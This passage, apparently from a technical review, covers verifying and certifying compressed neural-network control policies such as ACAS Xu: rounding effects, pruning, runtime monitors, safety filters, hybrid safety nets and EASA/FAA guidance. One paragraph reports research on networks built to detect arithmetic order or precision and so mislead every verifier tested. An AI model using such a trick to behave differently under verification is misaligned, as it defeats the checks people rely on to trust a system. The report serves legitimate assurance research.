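The proof of this theorem uses numbers whose length in bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so it does not show that 8-bit networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones. With the length fixed at 8 bits, anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, so the problem is in NP. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) revisits the question using logics with a fixed number of bits.

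For a policy with few inputs, an engineer may be able to run every case instead of using the solver, as Jia and Rinard did with rounded inputs. If a network receives five inputs as 8-bit integers, there are $2^{40}$ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At the speed they measured for their smaller ACAS Xu network, one processor core could run them all in 5.6 days, and 100 cores in about 80 minutes. The check is bit-exact if it runs the same integer code as the device. But 8 bits would divide the ACAS Xu distance range into steps of about 240 feet, which is coarse when a collision means passing within 500 feet.

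### Why a proof in real arithmetic can fail on hardware

Networks that keep 32-bit floating-point numbers also round, though much less. These numbers have about seven significant decimal digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, adding 1 to 100 million in this format gives 100 million, and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Subtracting the 100 million before adding the 1 gives 1.

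A network layer adds up dozens or thousands of products. The software library may add them in a different order on different processors, or divide the sum among several threads. A compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on the training server and the onboard computer, and an update to the compiler can change them again.

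Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. First, the verifier may make rounding errors in its own calculations and accept a false bound. ReluDiff guards against this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its range always includes the exact answer. Second, the deployed network makes its own rounding errors, which may push its output outside that range.

An attacker can exploit this gap. Henzinger and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard took a network that a verifier had proved robust in real arithmetic and found adversarial inputs for its floating-point version. In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the additions and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested could be misled this way. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but an assessor who receives a network from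 an outside supplier cannot rule out such behaviour by verifying the formula alone.

The margin rule can handle ordinary rounding errors. For a sum of 50 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 3 millionths of the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of the additions. An engineer can propagate such bounds through the layers to get a $\delta$ for the whole network, then prove the property with at least that much margin. The bound must cover every instruction the compiler may use, and it can become large in a deep network.

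Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum becomes too large for its storage. An 8-bit integer network with fixed rounding rules can therefore produce identical outputs on different computers, which makes it easier to ensure that the device runs the same network an engineer verified.

### When compression makes the proof easier

Removing whole units reduces the number of cases a verifier may have to consider. Pruning 60 of the 300 ReLU units in an ACAS Xu network would divide the number of possible on-off patterns by $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion. The verifier's work usually falls by much less, because a good verifier never examines most patterns. Pruning scattered weights leaves the number of units unchanged, although it may make it easier to show that some units stay on or stay off for all the inputs being checked.

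Pruning does not reliably make a network easier to certify. In the CACTUS results, Xu and Singh removed 70 per cent of the weights from a network trained for pruning, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 61.90 to 64.74 per cent. With larger changes to the images, certified accuracy fell from 34.76 to 32.46 per cent after pruning.

A more drastic step is to replace the network with a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below 1.5 metres, and each path through them ends in an action. All the states that follow the same path form a box and receive the same action, so an engineer can check an open-loop property by checking the action for each box that overlaps the property's input range.

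The warehouse robot from the previous section shows how simple a closed-loop proof can become. Suppose its top speed is 2 metres per second and it makes a decision every tenth of a second. A tree with one test makes it brake if the shelf is less than 1.5 metres away and drive on otherwise. If it drives on, it covers at most 0.2 metres before the next decision, which leaves at least 1.3 metres. It needs only 1 metre to stop, so it can never hit the shelf.

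That robot is safe but useless, because it always stops well short of the shelf. A better tree would let it continue slowly at short distances, but would need more tests of speed and distance. The true boundary between braking and driving on is a curve, and a tree of this kind can only approximate it with steps parallel to the axes. Each improvement in accuracy adds boxes to check. The problem is worse with many inputs, and a tree that tests individual pixels is rarely a good way to interpret a camera image.

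VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, extracts such trees from trained policies. It uses a version of DAgger that gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. The researchers obtained a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of Pong and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both performed as well as the networks they came from, but these are small problems with few inputs. A tree extracted from a larger policy may perform noticeably worse.

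## Limiting what the network can do in operation

When a policy network is too hard to verify, an engineer can follow Bloomfield and Rushby's advice and guard it with a simpler component. The proof is then about that component, so the engineer can often compress the policy again without repeating the proof.

### Switching to a backup controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software safely. It combines the network with a simpler backup controller and a safety monitor that chooses between them. Each control cycle has four steps:

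1. The sensors report the state, and the network proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out every state that this action could lead to before the next cycle, allowing for sensor error and disturbances.
3. If the backup could keep the machine safe from all of those states, the monitor passes the action on.
4. Otherwise, or if the network has not answered in time, the backup takes control.

Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup can take over. The engineer has to prove two statements:

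- Under the backup, a machine that starts in $R$ stays in $R$, and $R$ contains no unsafe state.
- Whenever the monitor accepts an action, the machine stays in $R$ until the next cycle.

If the machine starts in $R$, it therefore never leaves, whichever controller is in charge. The reasoning is the same as for a barrier certificate, but to prove one for a network, a verifier has to check the network's command in every state, whereas the monitor only has to check the command the network has just proposed.

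The monitor and the backup also need a guaranteed running time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that graphics processors make networks faster on average but cause highly variable delays, especially when several networks share one processor. They therefore use a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated parts, to run the monitor and backup in a separate domain from the network. If the network answers late or crashes, this only triggers the backup.

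The engineer also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the monitor returns control as soon as the machine is back inside the safe limit, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Requiring the machine to move some margin further inside the limit first prevents this.

### How early the monitor must act

Consider a warehouse robot that drives towards a shelf at speed $v$, brakes at a rate $b$ and needs a time $t_r$ to react. The monitor must trigger at a distance of at least

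$$d=\frac{v^2}{2b}+v\,t_r$$

A robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. It covers another 0.4 metres during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, so the monitor must trigger at 1.4 metres or more.

A real system needs a larger distance. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the reaction time does not include the wait for the next check, the robot can be just outside 1.4 metres at one check and 1.2 metres away at the next. The limit must therefore be 1.6 metres, or 1.65 metres with a possible sensor error of 5 centimetres. If a heavy load or a wet floor also halves the braking rate, the limit becomes 2.65 metres.

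The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds it takes the robot to react and stop, which raises the basic limit from 1.4 to 3.2 metres.

The limit can vary with speed. At half a metre per second, the same formula gives about 16 centimetres, so the monitor can let the robot approach the shelf slowly.

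### Correcting the action

A filter keeps the network in control and changes its action only as much as safety requires. One common type uses a control barrier function $B$, which is at or below zero as long as the machine can still stay safe. If the network proposes $\hat a$ in state $s$, the filter solves

$$\min_a\ \|a-\hat a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(f(s,a))\le(1-\lambda)\,B(s)$$

where $f$ is the motion model and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining margin that the machine may use up in one step.

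The robot's barrier function from the closed-loop proofs, $B=v^2/4-d$, illustrates this if reaction time is ignored. At 2 metres per second and 2 metres from the shelf, $B$ is −1. With $\lambda=0.1$, it may rise to at most −0.9 over the next tenth of a second. Continuing at full speed would raise it to −0.8, so the filter slows the robot to about 1.9 metres per second. A switching monitor set to 1.4 metres would not react yet and would brake hard later.

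The engineer has to prove that every safe state has at least one action that satisfies the condition. For this robot, full braking always satisfies it because braking leaves $B$ unchanged. When several conditions apply at once, as with a shelf ahead and a vehicle close behind, there may be no action that satisfies them all.

For a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, engineers can use a shield. They start with a finite model and mark the unsafe states. They forbid every action that could lead to a marked state, then mark any state that has no permitted actions left. They repeat these two steps until nothing changes. In operation, the machine takes the network's highest-scoring permitted action. The calculation has to cover every state in the model, so growth in the number of states is a problem here, as it is in reachability analysis.

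### Building the correction into the network

Donti and colleagues, whose method came up earlier, make the correction the last layer of the network. A system with a single state variable shows the calculation:

$$\dot x=x+u+w,\qquad |w|\le\tfrac12|x|,\qquad V=x^2$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, $u$ is the action, $w$ is the disturbance and $V$ is the Lyapunov function. Suppose $V$ must shrink at a rate at least equal to its current value. At $x=2$ the worst disturbance is 1, and the condition becomes $u\le-4$. If the network outputs −3, the layer changes it to −4, the nearest permitted action. It leaves −5 unchanged. The controller $u=-2x$ always meets the condition, so a permitted action always exists.

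The training algorithm can calculate gradients through this layer, so the network learns to perform well with the correction in place. Donti and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems, including a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor and a small power grid. Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning often became unstable under disturbances, both during and after training. Policies with the layer remained stable even under worst-case disturbances.

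An engineer can quantize the network in front of the layer without losing the guarantee, provided the layer itself still calculates accurately. Distilling the whole policy into a smaller network would lose the guarantee unless the engineer adds the layer back.

The guarantee concerns stability, meaning that the system returns to its resting point. An engineer would need a separate proof to show that a drone avoids a wall on the way back.

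### Repairing the network before deployment

Repair changes the network's weights, so it needs no extra component in operation. The prosthesis work by Majd and colleagues limits how much the commanded ankle angle can change from one step to the next. The table compares their method, NNRepLayer, with three others, using averages over 50 runs.

| Method | Violations repaired | Safe cases made faulty | Time |
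|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer | 98% | 0.19% | 112 s |
| Retraining | 98% | 0.28% | 101 s |
| Fine-tuning | 88% | 2.47% | 8 s |
| REASSURE, an earlier repair method | 19% | 85% | 30 s |

Retraining did almost as well on average, but it cannot give the formal guarantee that Majd and colleagues' method provides. In a separate test with a limit on the ankle angle itself, the network met the constraint around every tested sample after three rounds. These networks had 32 units in each hidden layer. The largest network they repaired had 256 units per layer, and the repair took up to ten hours.

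A few lines of code could enforce a limit this simple by clipping each command to the permitted change. This would work for every input, even if the network were compressed later. Repair is more useful for constraints that are harder to enforce during operation. It should come after compression, because rounding the repaired weights could bring a violation back.

### A hybrid of networks and table for ACAS Xu

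Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combine small networks with parts of the original lookup table. They divide the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. A verifier determines which advisories the network can issue within each box. A box passes if the table gives each of those advisories at one or more of the box's corners.

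A "safety net" stores the table's entries for the boxes that fail. In flight, a check module determines whether the current encounter falls in one of these boxes. If it does, the system uses the table's advisory, and otherwise it runs the network.

Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast bound-propagation tool took about 15 minutes for each set of networks, and exact verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it could not settle.

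According to the paper, the tables take up 4 gigabytes and the 45 networks from the Reluplex study take up 150 megabytes. Storing the corners of a box takes 24 bytes. The failed boxes take up 974 kilobytes for those networks, and 4.1 and 4.0 kilobytes for two newly trained designs.

These figures are hard to reconcile with later accounts. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, say the same study had 122 to 218 megabytes of networks and 39 to 162 kilobytes of table entries. Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote the study, gives only 3 megabytes for the networks in her *CertifAI* slides. The 3-megabyte figure is more plausible, because 45 networks with about 13,000 four-byte weights each take 2.3 megabytes in total.

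Pagetti also reports results for a wider range of speeds, which requires about 36.8 million boxes. One set of networks passed in 93.4 per cent of them after 29 days of computation. Storing the other 2.4 million boxes at 40 bytes each would take about 97 megabytes, far more than the networks take, and these boxes cover only encounters with no vertical separation.

The certification argument is that the tables can serve as the requirement because they are part of a standard that authorities have already recognised. The hybrid meets this requirement because each box has either passed the check or uses the table. The full assurance case has 120 elements. It includes simulations that compare the hybrid with the table, because the network is opaque and this leaves some doubt about whether the proven properties are the right ones. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*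 (Gabreau et al., 2022) later turned the argument into assurance-case patterns, based on an industry standard that was still being drafted.

This requirement is much more complete than the ten open-loop properties of the Reluplex study, but any fault in the table carries over to the hybrid. The fixed speeds are another weakness. Damour and colleagues chose them because slower aircraft mostly receive similar advisories, yet most of the collisions in Bak and Tran's level-flight simulations involved a slow own aircraft. Unlike Simplex's guarantee, the hybrid's depends on the network's behaviour in the boxes that passed, so the engineer has to check the boxes again after any further compression.

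### Whether the hybrid still needs a network

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. They ran the networks on every grid state and stored the table's advisory wherever a network gave a different one. In operation, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point, so it always gives the table's advisory for that point.

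| System | Grid states | Networks correct | Networks | Stored corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 gibibytes needed for the full ACAS X table, but that table covers far more states and stores a score for every advisory, while their system needs only the best one. A plain list of advisories at one byte per state would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the VCAS list to 17.4 MiB. The experiment therefore shows how to correct a network completely, but not that the network saves memory.

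*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses binary decision diagrams instead of a neural network. A binary decision diagram applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and merges branches that lead to the same results. It gives exactly the same advisory as the lookup table at every grid point. One of the paper's five diagrams covers nearly 90 million states with 483,638 nodes.

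They also compared five of the usual ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the tables advise no turn, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where they advise one. A safety net would therefore have to override the network in 30 to 43 per cent of the states that matter most. Some of the disagreement may arise because the networks were trained on a different version of the tables.

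Both of these exact designs keep only the best advisory and discard the scores that ACAS Xu needs when its sensors are imprecise. So neither can fully replace the table without another way to handle that uncertainty.

### Where guards fall short

A monitor can only react to what it measures. An independent laser scanner may be enough to detect a shelf, and the monitor can treat a missing or implausible reading as an obstacle. A monitor that relies on a camera and learned perception can fail in the same conditions as the policy.

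Some monitors instead try to detect inputs unlike the training data. Pagetti reports that these monitors may not be the best for safety, based on her group's tests on driving and drone tasks. Even a perfect detector can reject unusual inputs that the network handles correctly and miss the network's failures on ordinary ones. The group therefore recommends judging a monitor by how much it improves safety and how often the machine still completes its task.

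Frequent overrides can cancel the benefit of using a network. If a robot stops 30 times an hour and loses 10 seconds each time, it loses about 8 per cent of its working time. Training the network with the guard in place should reduce the number of overrides, as should a more accurate model, which lets the monitor wait longer before intervening. An engineer should measure the override rate again after compression, since a worse network may still be safe but trigger overrides much more often.

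A guard may also fail to detect poor performance. One of the 8-bit driving policies described earlier stopped before the line and never moved again. A monitor that only prevents collisions would not have intervened, however long the vehicle stayed there.

Military aircraft have long flown with a guard that seldom intervenes. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that predicts a crash into the ground and takes control at the last moment to pull the aircraft up. It has saved several pilots. But it guards a human pilot, not a neural network, and the terrain it avoids doesn't move.

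Recent evidence for guarded networks in collision avoidance is more limited. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets took 20 to 46 microseconds per decision on a workstation processor, well within the one-second cycle, but typical avionics are much slower.

The hardest cases are machines that cannot stop safely. A warehouse robot can brake, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, and a prosthetic ankle that locks in mid-stride could make its wearer fall. The backup for such machines has to be a working controller, such as the classical controller behind Donti and colleagues' method or the stored part of the ACAS Xu table, and it needs its own safety proof.

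Even a good backup cannot help in every state. If two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same altitude, too close to turn or climb away, no advisory can prevent a collision. The engineer has to show that the monitor acts before the aircraft reaches such a state, which again requires an assumption about how the intruder will fly.

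## What aviation authorities ask for

Tests, proofs and guards help an applicant only if an aviation authority accepts them as evidence. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Neither has finished its rules for learned functions, so for now an engineer with a compressed policy has to work with a software standard that fits neural networks badly and with non-binding European guidance that covers pruning and quantization.

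### Collision avoidance and air traffic control

Collision-avoidance equipment is on the aircraft and acts in the last minute or so before two aircraft would meet. Air traffic controllers work on the ground and keep aircraft miles apart long before that, using computers that track and predict flights. The two kinds of software also have different assurance scales, with development assurance levels for airborne software and software assurance levels for ground software.

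Today's standard collision-avoidance systems do not use neural networks to choose manoeuvres. Airliners carry TCAS II, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successors in the ACAS X family use lookup tables. One of these is ACAS Xu, whose standard appeared in 2020. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers compress and verify are experimental.

Learned perception is closer to approval than learned control. According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, the head of EASA's AI programme, forecast that an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. Such a system detects other aircraft but leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot or other equipment.

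EASA works through several examples in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). The airborne examples include visual landing guidance, with the Swiss company Daedalean, and automatic taxiing, with Boeing. The air traffic control examples include predicting climb and descent rates and working out the spacing between arrivals. These examples demonstrate the guidance, but EASA applied it only partially, so they do not count as approvals.

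Other projects are at an earlier stage. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that one finalist in a September 2026 EASA competition was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot. SafeOPS's *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* compares a research project on decision support for controllers with EASA's guidance.

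### Failure rates and assurance levels

For large aeroplanes, authorities classify failures by how severe their effects could be and allow a different average rate for each class. The severity also determines how rigorously engineers must develop any software that could cause the failure.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
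| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The figure for catastrophic failures comes from accident records. Historically, large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, a rate of one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. The targets for small aeroplanes are less strict, with a limit of one per million hours for the simplest.

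Engineers usually show that a system meets these rates by combining the known failure rates of its parts. That works for parts that can break at random, such as sensors and pumps. Software doesn't wear out, and a design error in it produces the same wrong result whenever the same situation arises. Authorities therefore require a more rigorous development process for software instead of a measured failure rate, which would take billions of hours of testing to establish at the strictest level.

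A wrong advisory from a network is also a design error. An engineer could still use a statistical test as supporting evidence, but would first have to convert the rate per hour into a rate per encounter. Suppose an aircraft has an encounter that requires an avoidance manoeuvre once in 10,000 hours, and the network may give dangerous advice at most once in 10 million hours. The network may then fail in at most one such encounter in 1,000, and about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure would support that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

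This calculation understates how strict the target is, because it counts only encounters that already require a manoeuvre. In the tail chase that Bak and Tran found, the aircraft would have passed thousands of feet apart if the network had advised nothing. A network that can create a conflict is a risk whenever another aircraft is in range. That happens far more often than once in 10,000 hours, so the permitted failure rate per encounter is proportionally lower.

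The software levels are a more immediate obstacle. Engineers normally develop TCAS II software to Level B, because a misleading advisory can be hazardous. For functions trained by supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, EASA will not initially accept applications whose learned components include Level A or Level B items. It also excludes the two highest software levels used in air traffic management. EASA would therefore not initially accept a network that replaced Level B collision-avoidance logic, however well it was compressed.

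Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give one item a lower level because an independent item covers its errors. EASA does not allow this for items inside what it calls an AI/ML constituent, which contains the network and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A guard inside the constituent therefore would not lower the network's level. The restriction leaves open what credit an applicant could get for a separate, conventional guard outside the constituent, so the applicant should raise the question early.

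### Why DO-178C fits a network badly

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Both the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show compliance. The standard has 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. Two of its central ideas are hard to apply to trained weights.

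One thing aviation authorities ask for is traceability between requirements and code, which trained weights lack. Engineers normally create it by breaking each system requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code for each. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) acknowledged that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully in this way.

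DO-178C allows engineers to load data separately from the program and verify it as data. This suits a lookup table, because a reviewer can compare every entry with the published standard. It suits a network less well, because nobody can say what value an individual weight should have. A reviewer also cannot verify the weights of a pruned and retrained network by comparing them with the original's, because pruning and retraining change them.

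The other idea is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level C, tests based on the requirements must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At Level A, testers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. If the code raises an alert when an intruder is both near and closing, testers need a test in which both are true, one in which only "near" is false, and one in which only "closing" is false.

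A program that runs an ACAS Xu network needs little more than a loop that multiplies and adds, and a check for whether each sum is negative. Running it on a single encounter executes every statement and almost certainly produces both outcomes of the check, since some of the 300 hidden units will be on and others off. One test can therefore achieve almost complete coverage, and would do so equally well with random weights.

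Writing each unit as a separate branch would not help much. Testers would then have to cover 600 outcomes, two for each unit, which they could probably do with a few dozen encounters. But the network's behaviour depends on the combination of these outcomes across units, and there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations.

Structural coverage is meant to reveal code that does not trace to any requirement. If the tests cover every requirement and some code has not run, that code may do something nobody intended. In a fully connected network, almost every weight takes part in every calculation, so unintended behaviour does not show up as code that the tests never run.

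The standard still works for the conventional software around the network. Engineers can use the usual methods to trace and test the program that does the multiplications, the code that rounds the inputs, and a safety monitor. A supplement, DO-333, lets applicants use mathematical proofs in place of some tests. An applicant who relies on a network verifier would normally have to qualify that tool, which may be difficult while leading verifiers still occasionally give wrong answers.

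The mismatch extends beyond software standards. In 2021, SAE International, an engineering standards body, published *SAE AIR6988*, a statement of concerns from its joint committee with EUROCAE. *SAE AIR6988* reviews the standards for aerospace software, hardware and whole systems, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development, and outlines what a new standard must provide. EASA similarly keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole but considers that the learned parts need substantially different methods.

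### EASA's learning assurance process

EASA calls its replacement for those parts learning assurance. The applicant has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new data and in difficult conditions. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

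The applicant first defines the operating domain by describing the conditions in which the whole system will operate, then listing the parameters and ranges that the network itself must handle. The range of one parameter may depend on another; an aircraft's permitted speeds, for example, may vary with altitude. Specialists must review whether the ranges and the dependencies between them are correct and complete.

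An applicant could use this step to exclude slow aircraft from a collision-avoidance network's domain, since most of the collisions in Bak and Tran's level-flight simulations involved a slow aircraft. But EASA also asks for requirements for monitoring the domain during operation and detecting unusual inputs. The aircraft would therefore need a way to detect that it was flying too slowly for the network, and another way to avoid collisions when it was.

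The applicant then sets requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution, origin and protection from corruption, for the quality of the labels, and for how well the data represent the operating domain. EASA expects separate, independent data sets for training, tuning during development and the final test, but may allow some overlap in low-criticality applications.

When a network is fitted to the ACAS Xu table, the origin of its labels is clear. But Julian and colleagues measured agreement over the whole table, which was also the source of the training data. This is a useful check of how accurately the network copied the table, but not an independent test. The aircraft will also fly between grid points, where the table has no entries. An applicant would therefore need to test the network on separate encounters and judge it by whether aircraft stay safely separated, not by whether it agrees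 with the table.

In the training step, the applicant documents the network's design, the training algorithm, the loss and the computers and software used. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data. The PAC-Bayes bounds described earlier are one example. EASA admits that no methods yet exist for meeting some of its harder objectives at the highest levels, which is one reason it excludes Levels A and B for now.

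The applicant then verifies the trained model. This includes measuring its performance on the independent test set, checking its behaviour against the requirements and confirming the generalisation bound. The applicant also checks that small changes in the input do not cause unacceptable changes in the output, and that the model remains reliable in unusual or adverse conditions.

During implementation, the applicant converts the trained model into the version that will run on the aircraft, which EASA calls the inference model. The applicant must then repeat the performance, stability and robustness checks on this version, because the aircraft may use a different processor and store the model's numbers in fewer bits. The applicant also tests the inference model as part of the system.

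### What a compressed network has to show

EASA's Objective LM-06 covers compression after training. The applicant must document any optimisation that may affect the model's behaviour, such as pruning or quantization, and assess its effect on behaviour or performance. Because such optimisation belongs to the training step, verification of the trained model should come afterwards and apply to the compressed network.

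Further objectives apply when an engineer converts the model for the onboard computer. The applicant must identify every conversion or optimisation and the tools and hardware used for it, and assess its effect. The applicant must also verify that these changes have not adversely altered the model's defined properties, and examine the differences between the training computer and the onboard one.

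The table applies this sequence to a compressed ACAS Xu network. The objectives come from EASA, but the suggested evidence draws on the research described in earlier sections.

| Step | Question for the applicant | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning or quantization after training | What did each change do to behaviour? | Changed advisories and simulated collision risk after every stage |
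| Verification of the trained model | Does the compressed network meet its requirements? | Independent encounters, open-loop proofs and a closed-loop analysis |
| Conversion | Do the required properties still hold? | Proofs or tests on the converted file, or a proven bound on the difference |
| Verification on the aircraft's computer | Does the computer run the verified network? | Identical integer outputs, or a margin for rounding error, plus measured running times |

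EASA requires the applicant to define the properties that matter before converting the model, then show that the compressed network still has them. It does not require the compressed network to match the original on every input, which is sensible because agreement with the original proved a poor guide to safety in the compression studies. It also does not set a percentage of agreement that would be enough.

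An applicant who listed only average accuracy could easily report that conversion had preserved every defined property. The protection therefore depends partly on whether the authority's reviewers notice which properties are missing from the list.

The objectives also let the applicant choose between testing and proof. An applicant who cannot show that a proof about the original network also holds for the compressed one should concentrate on the compressed network and treat results for the original as development records.

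Under DO-178C, engineers must qualify a tool that could insert an error into airborne software, unless they fully verify its output. EASA supports the same principle for AI-based tools. A team that verifies its compressed network thoroughly may therefore not have to qualify the program that pruned or quantized it. Relying on the program to preserve the network's behaviour is likely to be much harder, because the team would have to show that the program does so reliably.

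All of this is guidance, and EASA warns that it is neither definitive nor a guarantee of approval. EASA can still apply it to an individual aircraft project through a certification review item, which records how the applicant and EASA will handle an unusual issue.

### The proposed European rules

The next step is binding regulation, for which EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and should maintain the current level of safety.

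The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that it sets up a generic framework, which a second proposal will apply to the rules for individual parts of aviation. The first proposal includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning (which looks for patterns in unlabelled data) and leaves reinforcement learning for later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA's aim of encouraging "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which is consistent with the agency's caution about Levels A and B.

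EASA wrote the concept paper as a basis for this rulemaking, so the objectives on optimisation and conversion are a reasonable guide to what an applicant should prepare for. EASA may still change the wording in response to comments on the proposal.

The public comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued its second proposal, planned for 2026. The rulemaking will affect both airborne and ground systems. The regulations listed in the terms of EASA's rulemaking task include those on air traffic management and ground equipment.

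### The unfinished industry standard

Authorities often rely on industry standards such as DO-178C for technical detail. The corresponding standard for machine learning will be ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. The joint committee that produced the statement of concerns has been working on it since 2019.

The standard, ED-324, has not been published. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment from August 2025 until the middle of September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same August gave June 2026 as the publication target (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due by the end of June 2027.

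An applicant can use the draft to prepare, but cannot yet claim compliance because the standard is unfinished. Once it is published, the authorities will still have to decide whether to accept it and for which software levels.

The delay matters in the United States too, because the FAA intends to use industry standards. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles instead of a detailed list of objectives like EASA's. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses, proceed in small steps, and work within existing aviation safety requirements. It also distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in operation, from learning systems, which keep changing.

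A compressed policy with frozen weights is a learned system in this sense, so it does not change after approval. If the manufacturer later prunes it or changes its precision, the result is a new design that needs its own assessment. Until a standard is accepted, an American applicant has to agree on the details with the FAA for each project.

The European space sector's machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, also includes a test after post-training optimisation, as EASA's guidance recommends. Handbooks in this series are advisory, and the safety of an uncrewed spacecraft is a different matter from the safety of an airliner.

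### Table-fitted and reinforcement-learning policies

The unfinished rules favour policies trained by supervised learning. Issue 02 and the proposed regulation both cover this method, which includes fitting a network to the ACAS Xu table. Policies trained by trial and error do not yet have an equivalent route to approval.

EASA (2026) has begun to fill this gap with Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released in June, which adds reinforcement learning and what EASA calls Level 3 AI, or advanced automation. Comments closed on 12 August. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027.

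For a table-fitted network, an assessor can check whether each label is correct and whether the states cover the operating domain. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no labels, so the applicant would have to justify the reward and the simulator, and show that training included enough dangerous situations. Without a table of correct advisories, the final test would have to rely on safety requirements and closed-loop runs.

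If an engineer trains a large policy by reinforcement learning and distils it into a smaller network, the smaller network might qualify for the existing guidance on a literal reading, even if the large one does not, because it is trained by supervised learning. But EASA's data requirements include the origin and quality of the labels. Here every label comes from a policy that nobody has assured, and a smaller network that copied it faithfully would reproduce its mistakes.

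The applicant could answer this objection by proving directly that the student is safe, or by checking the labels with an independent method. The ACAS Xu table is less open to it because the table comes from a written model and belongs to a recognised standard.

A policy may also fall outside the current guidance if it has too little human oversight. EASA classifies a network as Level 1 if it advises a pilot, who then decides and flies the manoeuvre. It is Level 2 if it selects and carries out the manoeuvre while a person keeps full oversight and can override it. It is Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover, if it has full authority and a person only monitors it remotely, or nobody does. ACAS Xu is designed for unmanned aircraft, so whether the guidance covers its network could depend on what the remote pilot can do in the seconds available.

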